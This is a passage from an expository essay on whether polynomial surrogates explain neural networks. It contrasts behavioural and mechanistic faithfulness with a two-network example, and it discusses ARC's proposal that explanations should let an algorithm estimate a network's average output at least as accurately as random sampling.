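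In a simple setting with 10,000 sample points and neighborhoods that each hold 1% of the data, ρ is about 10. The extra term is then about as large as for a single surrogate fitted to 100 points, the number in each neighborhood. Wider neighborhoods make the guarantee stronger, but a simple function usually fits them less well. Li and colleagues found that, on standard regression datasets, neighborhoods could overlap enough to strengthen the guarantee without a large loss of fit. A single polynomial for the whole population is the extreme case where ρ is 1, so its fit on the sample is the easiest to trust on new inputs. A lower degree also strengthens the guarantee because it reduces the complexity.

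### One function, two mechanisms

Even a polynomial that is exact everywhere may not reveal how a network works. The small network f(x, y) = max(0, x + y − 1), with inputs between 0 and 1, has one hidden unit. Here is another network, with two:

g(x, y) = max(0, x + y) + max(0, 1 − x − y) − 1

The first unit of g always outputs x + y on this domain. If the inputs add up to more than 1, the second unit outputs 0, and g outputs x + y − 1. If they add up to less than 1, the second unit outputs 1 − x − y, and the terms cancel, so g outputs 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input in the square, and any polynomial, including the quadratic q, approximates both equally well there.

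But f outputs 0 for small inputs because its unit is off, while g does so because two active units cancel. Switching off one of those two units would therefore change g's output for small inputs, whereas switching off f's unit would have no effect there.

| Input | Output of f and g | f with its unit off | g with its second unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

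An engineer could not use q to decide which unit to remove or monitor. The mechanism also matters for inputs outside the square. At (−1, −1), f gives 0 and g gives 2, while q gives about 3.5. Someone who knew each network's steps could predict both outputs, but no test inside the square could distinguish the networks.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws this distinction in general terms. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer also closely match the model's, over some distribution of inputs. The formula for f is behaviorally faithful to g on the square, but at (0.2, 0.2) its only intermediate value is 0, while the units of g output 0.4 and 0.6. The polynomial q has no intermediate values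 corresponding to the units of either network.

They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four criteria:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, a term from the philosophy of science.
- Causal-mechanistic: it describes how one step brings about the next.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show it to be wrong.

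A polynomial fitted to a network's outputs is falsifiable, since one can compare its predictions with the network's. But it fails as a causal account, because its terms are not steps that the network carries out. The criteria still allow some polynomials to count as explanations. A bilinear layer is a polynomial, and one can check its outputs against the real activations. A chain of such polynomials would be a much better candidate for an explanation than a single polynomial in the original inputs, even if both gave identical outputs.

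### When outputs are enough

Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and that people can interpret. It doesn't have to describe the model's internal steps. For many purposes this is reasonable. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what would have changed the decision, and f and g give the same answer to every such question about ordinary applications. A regulator who asks whether a lender's model treats two groups differently is also asking about outputs. Many people who need an explanation have no access to the weights.

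Günther and colleagues' criterion also concerns outputs. It treats f and g as the same function, so an explanation can be fully informative in their sense without describing the mechanism. Requiring every explanation to describe a mechanism would make explanations harder to produce without helping most applicants.

This defense of premise 4 still depends on premise 3, because the polynomial has to be accurate for the altered applications the applicant cares about. It also doesn't help people who want to edit the network or trust it on unfamiliar inputs, because they have reason to care whether a zero comes from an inactive unit or from a cancellation.

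### Explanations for a computer to use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still requires an explanation to make predictions and describe a mechanism, but doesn't require that humans be able to understand it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an algorithm given a network's weights and an explanation of the network should estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. With N random runs, the expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an explanation that passes this test always exists.

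Nothing stated so far prevents the explanation from containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, fixes the first at random, and asks for the average over the second. The explanation has to help for a typical choice of the first part, and there are far too many choices for it to list the answers.

The estimate must also be mechanistic, meaning that the algorithm deduces it from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose the algorithm's initial estimate of the average output is 0, based on an uninformative explanation. It then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1, but a mechanistic algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100. Cumulant propagation, which passes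 low-order statistics from layer to layer, counts as mechanistic.

Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

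Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If a network misbehaves on one input in a trillion, answering "never" gives a smaller expected squared error than estimating the rate from a million runs. ARC hopes that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

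The principle allows the explanation to be about as large as the network. In 2026 ARC was still hoping for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. ARC expects that people may find such explanations as incomprehensible as the networks. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalize, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If ARC is right about trained networks, a short polynomial can't fully explain one, though it might still be a useful summary.

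A low-degree polynomial would do fairly well on ARC's questions at moderate accuracy. Suppose a network's inputs are random bits, and its Fourier expansion cut off after degree three has an R² of 0.98. Suppose also that each question is to estimate the network's average output when a random half of the bits are fixed. A missing term causes an error only if all its bits are fixed, because otherwise it averages to zero. Every missing term has at least four bits, so this happens at most one time in sixteen. The missing terms make up 2% of the variance, so the average squared error is at most a sixteenth of that, or 0.125% of the variance. Sampling would need at least 400 runs per question to guarantee the same accuracy.

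But ARC's test applies at every level of accuracy, and more time reduces the error of sampling but not the error of the cubic. One could sample only the difference between the network and the cubic, which would take at least 25 times fewer runs than sampling the network directly. That would make the cubic useful in practice, but ARC would not count the result as mechanistic, because sampling the difference doesn't explain its average.
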